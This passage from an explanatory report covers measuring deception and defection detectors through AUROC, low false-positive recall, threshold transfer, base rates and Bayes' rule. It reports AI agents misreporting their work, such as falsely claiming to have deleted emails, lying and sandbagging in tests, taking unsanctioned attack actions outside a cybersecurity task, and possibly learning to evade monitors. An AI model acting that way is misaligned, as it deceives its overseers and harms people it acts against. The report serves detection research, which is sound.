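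AUROC gives little information about how a detector performs at low false positive rates. The part of the ROC graph with a false positive rate below 1% covers only 1% of the area, so performance there can change AUROC by at most 0.01. A detector that caught no lies until its false positive rate reached 2%, and all of them from then on, would have an AUROC of 0.98 but would be useless to anyone who needs a false positive rate of 1% or less.

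Real detectors rarely behave so badly. If the scores of lies and honest answers form two bell curves of equal width, as in signal detection theory, AUROC does determine recall at each limit:

| AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 25% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

Even under this favorable assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95, which most papers would present as a strong result, misses half the lies when its false positive rate is limited to 1%.

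The assumption can also fail badly. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested probes on AI agents doing everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. They pressured the agents, for example by limiting their queries or sending a notice that threatened their future use. In one task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota before deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the ones it was supposed to. A language model labeled the agents' reports by comparing them with the record of what the agents had seen and done. Zhang and colleagues then ran the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on its activations. The probes therefore picked up how a second model processed the transcript and had no access to the agent's own activations.

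The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 332 runs by Gemini models, 37 of which contained a false claim. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless turns, it caught seven of the 37 (18.9%). At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught them all. If the scores for the two classes had followed bell curves of equal width, this AUROC would have meant a recall of about 71% at the 1% limit. The comparison is rough, because the limit applies to turns while recall is measured over whole runs. The test is also small, so the 18.9% recall has a 95% interval from about 10% to 34%. Even so, recall clearly depends on where the limit is set between 1% and 5%, and AUROC doesn't reflect that choice.

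Zhang and colleagues also combined three probes to catch concealment and evasive wording as well as false claims. The combination had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 17.9%, 35.9% and 74.4% of deceptive runs at the same three limits.

Strict limits on false positives can also make differences between detectors look larger. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compares probes for harmful text used on the model they were trained on with probes transferred to another model. The probes ranked in the same order by recall at a 10% false positive rate as by AUROC, but the gaps between them were wider. On one data set, recall was 82% for a probe used on its own model and 55% for one transferred without adjustment.

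### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

A detector's AUROC also depends on the kinds of lie in the test. Natarajan and colleagues report that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on data sets that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). This was impressive because the probe had been trained only on simple facts under two pretend instructions. Later studies tested similar probes on more kinds of lie and found much lower scores.

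Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench (2025) to test lie detectors. It contains lies and honest answers given in six settings by open-weight models, whose internals anyone can study. In some settings, the model lies because its instructions tell it to. In others, it denies having dangerous knowledge or keeps a secret it learned in training. Goyal, Cen and Ho report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that existing detectors consistently failed on some types of lie, especially those that the transcript alone doesn't reveal.

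Goyal and colleagues used the same data to measure how much a probe's performance depends on whether the lies resemble its training data. They trained probes on one setting, in which a model judges whether simple statements are true and is sometimes told to deceive. With the most training data and the fullest access to the model's internals, AUROC averaged 0.99 on new statements in that setting but 0.67 on other kinds of lie. When the lie was a wrong answer to a question about hazardous knowledge, the probes for two of the models performed at about chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.47. More training examples usually made results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra examples taught the probe more about one type of lie, possibly including traces of the instruction to deceive.

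Some detectors' AUROCs fall well below chance. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained several types of probe on 1,000 examples from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four Liars' Bench settings. In the setting where a model falsely denied having hazardous knowledge, a standard probe's AUROC was 0.14 and 0.13 at two depths in the network, so it scored honest answers above lies about 86–87% of the time. Kretschmar and colleagues had also found a similar AUROC, 0.12, in this setting.

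Reversing the scores would turn 0.13 into 0.87, but this would help only someone who already knew which type of lie to expect. In another setting, where a model lies about itself to win a game, the deeper probe had an AUROC of 0.84, and reversing its scores would give 0.16. The activations do contain usable information about the false denials. Moustafa and colleagues trained a separate probe on half the cases from the false-denial setting, using activations from a follow-up question, and it reached at least 0.94 on the other half.

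Natarajan and colleagues found a similar gap with Gemma 2 on ten data sets. A probe trained with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' default instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, while probes trained and tested on the same data set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Natarajan's team then wrote 57 other pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, some aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The best single probe averaged 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each data set raised the average to 0.797, but the team made those picks after seeing the test results, so this is a ceiling that a user could not expect to reach.

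Fine-tuned detectors have the same weakness. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled answers in 12 settings, then trained their Gemma detectors on half the lie types and tested them on the other half, with equal numbers of lies and truths. On the types in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types, it stayed around 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. If the scores for lies and truths followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch about 9% of lies at a 1% false positive rate.

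In the same study, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no training. That is encouraging, but some transcripts contained an explicit instruction to lie, so any detector that reads the whole transcript could trivially spot the lie.

These results mean that a detector's AUROC on one set of lies poorly predicts its AUROC on another, though Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' scores could still be correct for the lies they tested. This is a problem for anyone worried about strategic deception by future models, because they can't train a detector on examples of it.

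### Moving a threshold to new text

A detector may be applied to unfamiliar honest text as well as unfamiliar lies. Its threshold is set on a particular sample of honest cases, and a threshold that flags 1% of that sample may flag a different share of other honest cases. Researchers call this problem threshold transfer, or calibration transfer.

A difference in spread alone can change the false positive rate. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) gives an example from watermarking, in which software puts a hidden statistical pattern into AI-generated text and a detector later looks for it. Innocent text of every kind had an average score near zero, but the scores of human writing and of other models' text spread more widely than those of the original model's unmarked text. A threshold that flagged about 0.9% of the original model's unmarked text flagged 4.7% of human writing. Setting the threshold on four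 kinds of innocent text at once kept the false positive rate near the target for each of them but modestly reduced recall.

The gap can be larger with text from real users. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found that when a safety detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts, it flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

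A lie detector can also raise false alarms more often in use than on the data used to set its threshold. Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds for three of their detectors so that 1% of Alpaca responses, which are answers to ordinary instructions, would raise an alarm. Natarajan and colleagues note that probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues often flag harmless fiction and role-play. A probe whose threshold was set on Alpaca could therefore have a false alarm rate far above 1% on a service where people mostly ask for stories.

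Cooney and colleagues' results show how much the threshold can matter. When they moved from models instructed to lie to models they had trained to lie, the median AUROC of the Goldowsky-Dill type of probe fell from 0.91 to 0.75, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Another probe, which reads the activations when a model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied, also had a median AUROC of 0.75 on the trained liars, but its balanced accuracy was 0.65. The two probes ranked lies and truths about equally well overall, so the difference in balanced accuracy must come from the shape of their ROC curves or from where their thresholds fell. A low balanced accuracy doesn't prove that a threshold failed to transfer. If the scores for lies and truths followed bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.75, a threshold that kept the false positive rate at exactly 1% would give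 a balanced accuracy of only 0.54, because the detector would miss more than 90% of the lies.

A mistake in setting the threshold may also have inflated the best-known result in this field. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the published code. The method described was to average the token scores within each honest response, then set the threshold so that 1% of responses exceeded it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceeded it, which gives long responses more weight. With the threshold set as described, recall was 73.2%. Since correcting the threshold lowered recall, the original must have been too low, and more than 1% of the honest responses presumably exceeded it. AUROC would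 not have changed, because it doesn't use a threshold.

The software's default threshold can be just as arbitrary. In one of Moustafa and colleagues' tests, two probes had AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.62. At the default of 0.5, the first caught 96% of the lies and the second caught none.

### How many honest cases to test

To measure a low false positive rate, a researcher needs enough honest cases to produce a reasonable number of false alarms. With 100 honest cases and a true rate of 1%, she would expect one false alarm, and has a 37% chance of seeing none. The table gives the approximate 95% interval when the number of false alarms comes out exactly as expected:

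| Honest cases | Interval for a measured rate of 1% | Interval for a measured rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% | not measurable |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 0.003% to 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 0.94% to 1.06% | 0.08% to 0.12% |

The accuracy of a measured false-alarm rate depends mainly on the number of false alarms observed. Ten false alarms determine the rate to within a factor of about two, and 100 determine it to within about a fifth. Measuring a 1% rate usefully therefore requires at least 1,000 honest cases, and preferably 10,000. A 0.1% rate requires ten times as many.

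Showing that a false-alarm rate is below some limit can take fewer cases. If a detector raises no alarms on *n* honest cases, the researcher can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. She would need about 300 cases without an alarm to rule out a rate of 1% or more, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1% or more.

These numbers assume independent cases, so 10,000 turns from 200 runs count as fewer than 10,000 cases. The same numbers apply to the cases used to set the threshold. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports 20 random splits of a test into 200 and 800 cases, with a target false positive rate of 5%. The measured rates ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. The type of text stayed the same across splits, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation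 of about 1.7 points with samples of that size.

### Choosing between the measures

Moustafa and colleagues make a good case for AUROC when the question is scientific. They wanted to know how well a model's activations separate lies from truths, and how that changes with the layer, the type of probe and the type of lie. A threshold would have added an arbitrary choice to every comparison. Hopkins and colleagues similarly chose AUROC over accuracy because a detector that ranks answers well can have poor accuracy if its threshold is in the wrong place.

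AUROC also makes better use of a small test set, because it compares every lie with every honest case. Zhang and colleagues' AUROC of 0.979 has a standard error of about 0.02 by the usual formula, while their recall at the 1% limit is uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way.

Anyone deploying a detector needs to know its threshold, and an average over all thresholds includes many that nobody would choose. Moustafa and colleagues accept this, and leave strict false positive limits to later work. Someone deciding whether to use a detector needs its recall at a stated false positive limit, with the threshold fixed before the test and the false positive rate measured on honest cases like those it will be used on. They also need the base rate to work out how often an alarm would be right.

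Two detectors with the same AUROC can suit different tasks. Suppose one gives 60% of lies a higher score than any honest answer and can't distinguish the other 40% from honest answers. Another gives all lies scores spread evenly among those of the top 40% of honest answers. Both have an AUROC of 0.80. At a 1% false positive rate, the first catches 60% of the lies and the second catches 2.5%. But the second can clear 60% of honest answers without clearing any lies, which the first can't do.

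## Estimating how often deception or defection occurs

Researchers can measure a detector's recall and false positive rate by testing it, but they usually can't measure the base rate this way, because they chose the share of lies in the test. Anyone using the detector has to estimate how often deception or defection occurs among the cases it will judge, and the estimate depends heavily on which cases they count.

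### Choosing a reference class

Suppose a Diplomacy player wants to know how likely her alliance is to break. In the games that Niculae and colleagues studied, the rate was 23% for friendships that had lasted at least ten seasons, and hers has lasted ten. But her ally has had four other alliances this long and broke three of them, which suggests 75%. He may also be losing the game, in which case the rate for losing players would apply too.

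Any single case belongs to many classes, and deception or defection has a different frequency in each. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability as a frequency, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That advice doesn't specify how reliable the statistics must be. It also fails when two classes overlap and neither is narrower. For example, there may be figures for losing players and for ten-season alliances, but none for losing players in ten-season alliances.

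In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that people who think of probability as a degree of belief, or as a physical tendency, also face the reference class problem. He treats conditional probability, the probability of an event given certain facts, as the basic notion. On this view, the player has one chance of being betrayed given the alliance's age and another given her ally's record, and neither is the single true chance.

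She still has to decide whether to guard her border. Her ally's record is the narrower class, but it covers only four alliances, and three breaks in four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. A common compromise is to count the broader class as some number of imaginary cases. If its 23% rate counts as ten extra alliances, 2.3 of them broken, the estimate is (3 + 2.3) / (4 + 10) = 38%. With four imaginary alliances it would be 49%, and with forty, 28%. The right number of imaginary alliances depends on how much players differ from one another, since a broad average is a poor guide to any one player if players vary a lot. If she can't measure that variation, her estimate should be a range of about 28% to 49%, given along with the classes it came from.

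*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can efficiently reduce the reference class problem for anyone making predictions about many cases at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. An operator with thousands of finished AI runs can take the runs for which two reference classes give different rates and check which rate was closer to the observed one, but a player with only one ally can't make that comparison.

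### How often people lie

The familiar claim that people tell one or two lies a day goes back to two diary studies. DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996), in *Lying in Everyday Life*, had 77 students and 70 people from the local community record their conversations for a week, along with every attempt to mislead someone. The same diaries give very different rates depending on the unit:

| | Students | Community |
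|---|---|---|
| Lies per person per day | 1.96 | 0.97 |
| Lies per recorded conversation | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| People who lied at least once in the week | 99% | 91% |

The rate per conversation overestimates the rate for conversations in general. Participants recorded conversations of ten minutes or more, plus any shorter ones in which they lied, so the denominator leaves out short honest conversations. A rate per day can't be used in a confusion matrix, because a day contains no fixed number of statements.

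The average also describes few people. For *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The mean was 1.65, in line with the diaries, but 59.9% had told none and only about 23% had told one or two. Just 5.3% of respondents told half of all the lies.

Part of that concentration may come from looking at a single day. When Serota and colleagues reanalysed DePaulo's student diaries, which cover a week, the most frequent 9% of liars told only 26% of the lies. But some people still lie often over longer periods. HealthDay, a health news service, describes a study in which 630 people kept diaries for three months. Three-quarters told zero to two lies a day, about 6% averaged more than six, and the top 1% told more than 15.

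The share of people who have lied at least once also rises with the length of the period. In *A few prolific liars in Japan*, 62.6% of participants had lied in the past day and 96.4% in the past month.

Another of these surveys shows why the denominator is worth checking. *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars* reports that six people, "less than 1%" of the participants, told 38.5% of the lies. It also gives a mean of 1.61 lies per person and a maximum of 20. The six therefore told at most 120 lies, so there were at most 312 lies in total and at most 194 participants. That makes the six at least 3% of the sample, which contradicts the "less than 1%" figure.

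The estimate also depends on what counts as a lie. DePaulo and colleagues counted misleading gestures and literal truths told to deceive, but not answering "fine" to "How are you?" Participants in *From vulnerability to duplicity* reported 2.89 white lies and 0.69 big lies a day, so counting only big lies would reduce the rate to about a fifth of the total.

All these figures rely on people being honest about their lying. Serota and Levine (2014), who studied prolific liars in the UK, cite research in which self-reported lying correlated with other measures of lying. But the correlation can be weak. In *From vulnerability to duplicity*, the big lies people admitted to had a correlation of only 0.15 with their cheating on an anagram task.

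Laboratory experiments avoid self-reports, but their results form a separate reference class. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying* found that 42% of men and 38% of women lied in such experiments. The similarity to the 40.1% of Serota's respondents who had lied in the past day is a coincidence, since the experiments cover a single task set by a researcher and Serota's figure covers a whole day of talking. The rate also depends on the task. According to Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, the same meta-analysis found lying in 52% of cases when the task had more than two possible outcomes and 30% when it had two.

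Defection rates also vary with the set-up. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments described earlier, players defected in 26% of decisions when they knew about the game beforehand and in 34% when it came as a surprise.

### Spies whom nobody caught

Espionage statistics omit spies who were never caught. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) outlines how an analyst might still estimate the rate of espionage. The analyst would start with the 139 Americans known to have spied between 1940 and 1994, add estimates of how many others the authorities caught but kept secret and how many they never caught, and divide the total by the number of people who had access to critical information in those years.

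If there were five million such people, an invented figure, about one in 36,000 would be a known spy. If there were also nine unknown spies for every known one, the rate would be one in 3,600. Most of that second estimate depends on the figure of nine, which is a guess.

A screening programme tests an agency's current employees, so it needs the rate of spying among them, which even a correct total of past and present spies would not give. The 139 known spies amount to about 2.5 a year. If each had spied for four years before arrest, about ten of them would have been active at any one time. Of the spies caught since 1978, 38% were caught on their first attempt, so many known careers were very short. Spies who escape notice for decades would make up a larger share of those active today than of all spies to date.

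The National Research Council adds that the rate varies between agencies and over time. It notes that analysts in this position usually vary their assumptions over a reasonable range to see whether the conclusion changes, because the uncertainty comes mostly from judgment and very little from sampling.

### How often AI systems deceive

Published rates of deception or defection by AI systems range from a few in ten to one in ten thousand. Most of the high rates come from tests that researchers built to provoke the behaviour.

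In Hopkins and colleagues' lie-detection study, which used settings designed to elicit lies, the overall lie rates of four open-weight models ranged from 20.1% for Qwen3-235B to 41.7% for GPT-OSS-120B. But every model tested lied more than 76% of the time in the sandbagging scenarios, while the rates for sycophancy stayed below about 32%. An overall rate is an average across settings, so it depends on which settings the researchers included and in what proportion. A model that lies in 80% of sandbagging cases and 20% of others has an overall rate of 26% if a tenth of the cases are sandbagging, and 50% if half are.

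The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models faced the same simulations, so these rates can be used to compare the models, but neither is a rate for ordinary use.

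A developer can estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use by sampling ordinary work. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI took the beginnings of its own staff's real coding sessions, had the model write the next turn with simulated tools, and used a monitor to grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor gave grade 3 to 0.01% of the turns, the same share as for the previous model, and never gave grade 4.

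That rate is thousands of times lower than the rates in Hopkins and colleagues' tests, but provocation is only one reason for the gap. OpenAI counted all serious misbehaviour, whether or not it involved deceit, and left out minor lies. It also counted single turns.

The monitor may also have missed some cases. OpenAI tested it on 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled grade 3, grading each one ten times, and it caught them 97.6% of the time. If an earlier version of the monitor had found those transcripts, using them would overstate recall, much as relying on confessions does in polygraph research. When OpenAI removed each category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions in turn, to imitate a kind nobody had anticipated, the monitor gave grade 3 to fewer than half of the cases that deserved it.

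OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking says that error rates on a deliberately difficult set of prompts do not represent average traffic. OpenAI warns that its separate estimates from typical ChatGPT prompts are probably biased too, because real traffic and regenerated answers gave different rates for the same model. Someone who wants the base rate for customer service conversations should therefore sample those conversations.

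### Ten runs or nineteen actions

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a cybersecurity test in which some AI agents acted against real people and organisations outside the task. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, accounted for 17 of the actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Those counts give several rates:

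| What is counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one such action | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| Runs of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% |
| Runs of GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| Runs of the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| Models with at least one such run | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Actions per run | 19 in 122 | 0.16 |

Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs gives 15.6%, which is easy to misread as the share of runs that went wrong. It is nearly twice that share because some runs contained several actions.

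Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14% for 10 of 122, and about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 alone. The true uncertainty is wider because the runs were not independent. AISI says that most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and some runs influenced later ones.

A statistical interval does not account for differences between this test and other uses of the same models. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as having no legitimate solution. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The 8.2% is also an average across the models tested, so a larger share of Mythos 5 runs would probably have raised it.

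### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Operators often know only how many alarms a detector raises in use. The alarm rate is not the base rate, since it includes false alarms and leaves out missed events. If the base rate is *p*, then

alarm rate = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate.

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (alarm rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

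This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening. Suppose a detector with a recall of 50% flags 2% of an AI system's runs. The estimated base rate depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% |
| 0.5% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 2.0% |
| 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 0% |

At a false positive rate of 2%, false alarms alone would account for everything the detector flagged. At any higher rate, the formula would give a negative estimate, which would mean that chance or a wrong input had distorted the figures.

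When alarms are rare, a small error in the measured false positive rate can change the estimate a lot. As shown earlier, a rate of 1% measured on 1,000 honest runs could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, which puts the estimated base rate anywhere from 3.0% down to 0.4%. Likewise, every alarm behind OpenAI's 0.01% could have been false if the monitor wrongly gave grade 3 to one harmless turn in 10,000. The estimate also depends on recall. If the deception is of an unfamiliar kind and the detector catches only 25% of it, the 2.0% in the table becomes 4.2%.

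Psychologists use the same arithmetic when they ask people to toss a coin in private and pay those who report heads. Honest people report heads half the time, and people willing to lie always report heads. As a test for willingness to lie, a report of heads therefore has a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 50%. If 65% of participants report heads, then (65 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 30% of all participants were willing to lie, although the researchers can't tell which ones.

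Some developers report precision and recall without a false positive rate. AEI, an American think tank, summarises OpenAI's 2025 figures for a monitor that reads models' written reasoning. The monitor found deceptive reasoning in 4.8% of responses from the model o3 and 2.1% of those from GPT-5-thinking, with 81% precision and 84% recall. If 4.8% is the share of o3's responses that the monitor flagged, and the precision was measured on o3, then 3.9% of o3's responses were flagged correctly and 0.9% wrongly. Dividing 3.9% by the recall gives a base rate of 4.6%.

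The same calculation for GPT-5-thinking gives 2.0%, which is too high because precision falls when the event becomes rarer. The o3 figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.96%, and putting that into the Rogan-Gladen formula gives (2.1 − 0.96) / (84 − 0.96) = 1.4%. On these assumptions, deceptive reasoning fell by 70% between the two models, compared with a 56% fall in the alarm rate.

An operator who doesn't trust the measured recall can check samples by hand. Suppose 10,000 runs produce 200 alarms, and reviewers find that 100 are right. They then check 500 random runs that raised no alarm and find no deception or defection. The base rate is at least 1%. It could be higher, because the clean sample limits how many cases could have gone undetected but doesn't rule them out.

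### When nobody has seen the event

If nobody has found an event in *n* independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is the same limit given earlier for false alarms. It comes from setting the chance of finding none, (1 − *p*)^*n*, to 5% and solving for the true rate *p*. After 1,000 cases without an event, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would be 3,000 events a day for a service that handles a million cases a day.

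Applied to the hand-checked sample, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/500, or 0.6%, on the rate of events among the 9,800 runs that raised no alarm. That is at most about 59 missed events, so the base rate is between 1% and about 1.6%.

The rule assumes that whoever checks the sample recognises every event. If a detector with 50% recall does the checking, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The rule also applies only to cases like those in the sample. A million coding sessions with no observed events would put a very low limit on the rate in coding sessions but would not limit the rate in negotiations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says of its own alignment tests that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

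When there are no relevant cases, as with strategic deception by a model that nobody has built yet, an analyst can try a range of prior rates, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and check whether her decision is the same for all of them. If it is, she doesn't need a better estimate. If the decision changes between 0.1% and 1%, she needs data that can show where in that range the rate falls.

A little evidence can narrow such a range. Suppose she gives equal weight to rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, then sees 1,000 cases with no deception or defection. The chance of that result is about 0.004% if the true rate is 1%, 37% if it is 0.1%, and 90% if it is 0.01%. The sample practically rules out the 1% rate but only weakly separates the other two, leaving a weight of 29% on 0.1% and 71% on 0.01%.

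### Rates that respond to the detector

An estimate made before a detector comes into use may be wrong afterwards, because people may change their behavior in response. To allow for this, the National Research Council's model of espionage uses *p*(*a*) for the probability of a spy, where *a* is the screening policy. A tough policy makes spying less attractive, so it should lower the rate. The response also depends on how the policy works, and the Council expects testing at known intervals to be less effective than testing at unexpected times.

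People can also respond by learning to evade detection, which lowers recall without changing the base rate. The same can happen with an AI system if its developer trains it on the detector's verdicts. Training that penalises alarms can reduce their number either by making the system more honest or by teaching it to deceive in ways the detector misses.

Suppose a detector with a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 2% of runs before training and 1.2% afterwards. If the recall is still 50%, the base rate has fallen from 2% to 0.4%. But if the system deceives as often as before, recall has fallen to about 11%. An operator can't tell which happened from the alarm rate alone, and one who keeps using the old recall in the Rogan-Gladen formula will conclude in both cases that the system has become more honest.

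There is some evidence that models still have difficulty disguising their written reasoning. OpenAI tests whether its models can control the wording of that reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.2% of cases where the reasoning was 50,000 characters long. This is reassuring about deliberate disguise, but less so about habits a model might pick up in training without anyone asking for them.

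A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* averages GPT-5's rate of covert actions over 24 test environments. In 14% of samples the model showed awareness that its alignment was being evaluated, so Apollo Research could not rule out that it behaved better in the tests than it would in use. But within individual environments, the samples that showed awareness were not consistently more or less deceptive than the others.

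To tell whether a fall in alarms reflects a fall in deception or defection, an operator needs a measurement that the system has had no chance to adapt to. Reviewers can keep checking random runs by hand, including runs that raised no alarm, as long as nobody uses their findings for training. A second detector can also provide this measurement if nobody uses it for training or enforcement. If the first detector's alarms fall by half and the second's stay the same, the system has probably learned to evade the first.

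## Working out how often an alarm is right

Only 17% of the hypothetical lie detector's alarms were right, because only 5% of the 1,000 statements it classified were lies. Anyone who knows a detector's recall and false positive rate can calculate its precision at a different base rate, most quickly by using odds.

### Bayes' rule in odds

Odds compare the number of events with the number of harmless cases. With 50 lies and 950 honest statements, the odds that a statement is a lie are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The detector flags 40 of the lies and 190 of the honest statements, so the odds that a flagged statement is a lie are 40 to 190, or 4 to 19. These odds are four times the original odds because a lie is four times as likely as an honest statement to raise an alarm.

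The same steps work for any numbers. If there are *E* events and *H* harmless cases, the detector flags *E* × recall of the events and *H* × false positive rate of the harmless cases. Dividing one by the other gives

odds after an alarm = (*E* / *H*) × (recall / false positive rate).

*E* / *H* is the odds before the alarm, and recall divided by the false positive rate is the likelihood ratio. This is Bayes' rule in its odds form: odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio. Odds of 4 to 19 equal a probability of 4 / (4 + 19), or 17%.

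When the detector raises no alarm, the multiplier is the share of events it misses divided by the share of harmless cases it correctly leaves unflagged. Here that is 20% / 80%, or a quarter, so the odds of an event fall from 1:19 to 1:76. That is a probability of 1.3%, as in the table of counts.

The table shows how often an alarm is right for several likelihood ratios and base rates:

| Likelihood ratio | Base rate 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
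|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 18% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 83% | 36% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 95% | 69% | 17% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

A detector that catches 30% of lies at a 1% false positive rate has a likelihood ratio of 30. That is strong evidence by the standards of lie detection, but if one answer in 1,000 is a lie, only about 3% of its alarms will be right.

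### When a test beats the base rate

Meehl and Rosen (1955) applied this reasoning to psychological tests in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They required a test to lead to more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rate alone. *Bayes’ Rule for Clinicians* (Westbury, 2010) writes out the proofs that Meehl and Rosen only alluded to.

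If *p* is the base rate, a test's accuracy is *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × (1 − false positive rate). Always answering "no" has an accuracy of 1 − *p*. Subtracting this from the test's accuracy leaves *p* × recall − (1 − *p*) × false positive rate, which is above zero only if

*p* / (1 − *p*) > false positive rate / recall.

So the odds before the test must exceed one divided by the likelihood ratio. This is the same as requiring more than half of the alarms to be right, a condition that Finley's tornado forecasts failed. If the event is so common that "yes" is the better guess, the test has to beat "always yes" instead. By the same reasoning, the odds must then be below (1 − false positive rate) / (1 − recall). A detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% therefore improves on always guessing the more common outcome only where the base rate is between 20% and 80%.

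Rearranging the inequality gives the highest false positive rate at which half the alarms are still right:

highest false positive rate = recall × *p* / (1 − *p*).

For a detector that catches 90% of events, the limits are:

| Base rate | Limit if half of alarms must be right | Limit if 90% must be right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.001% |

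Recall can't exceed 100%, so for at least half the alarms about a rare event to be right, the false positive rate has to be roughly as low as the base rate or lower. Better recall can't make up for a high false positive rate, since raising recall from 90% to 100% relaxes each limit by only a ninth. It is also hard to verify that a detector meets these limits. By the rule of three, showing that a false positive rate is below 0.09% takes about 3,300 harmless cases without an alarm.

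*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) works through a hypothetical case close to the limit. Of 100,000 video and voice calls, 100 are attempts at fraud by someone using a synthetic face or voice. A defence stops 90 of these attempts and also interrupts about 100 (0.1%) of the 99,900 honest calls, so 90 of its about 190 interventions, or 47.4%, are right. With a recall of 90% at this base rate, the defence could interrupt at most 0.09% of honest calls for half its interventions to be right, and 0.1% is just above that limit.

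If the defence interrupts 1% of honest calls instead, it makes 999 false interventions and its precision drops to 8.3%. A vendor could describe either version as letting at least 99% of honest calls through.

The 90% in this example is the share of attacks prevented, which equals recall only if every detected attack is stopped, as Ho and colleagues assume. In practice some people will see the warning and send the money anyway. Those warnings would still be correct alarms, so recall would be higher than 90% and precision slightly higher than the example suggests.

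They also point out that a defence can raise its base rate by checking only the calls that matter, such as those that ask for a large transfer. If one in 100 of those calls is fraudulent, the defence that interrupts 1% of honest calls has a precision of 47.6% on them, compared with 8.3% on all calls, with the same detector.

### Why people misjudge alarms

Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues tended to confuse recall with precision, according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*. A clinician who knew that 80% of patients with a disorder showed a sign would ignore the base rate and conclude that a patient with the sign had an 80% chance of having the disorder.

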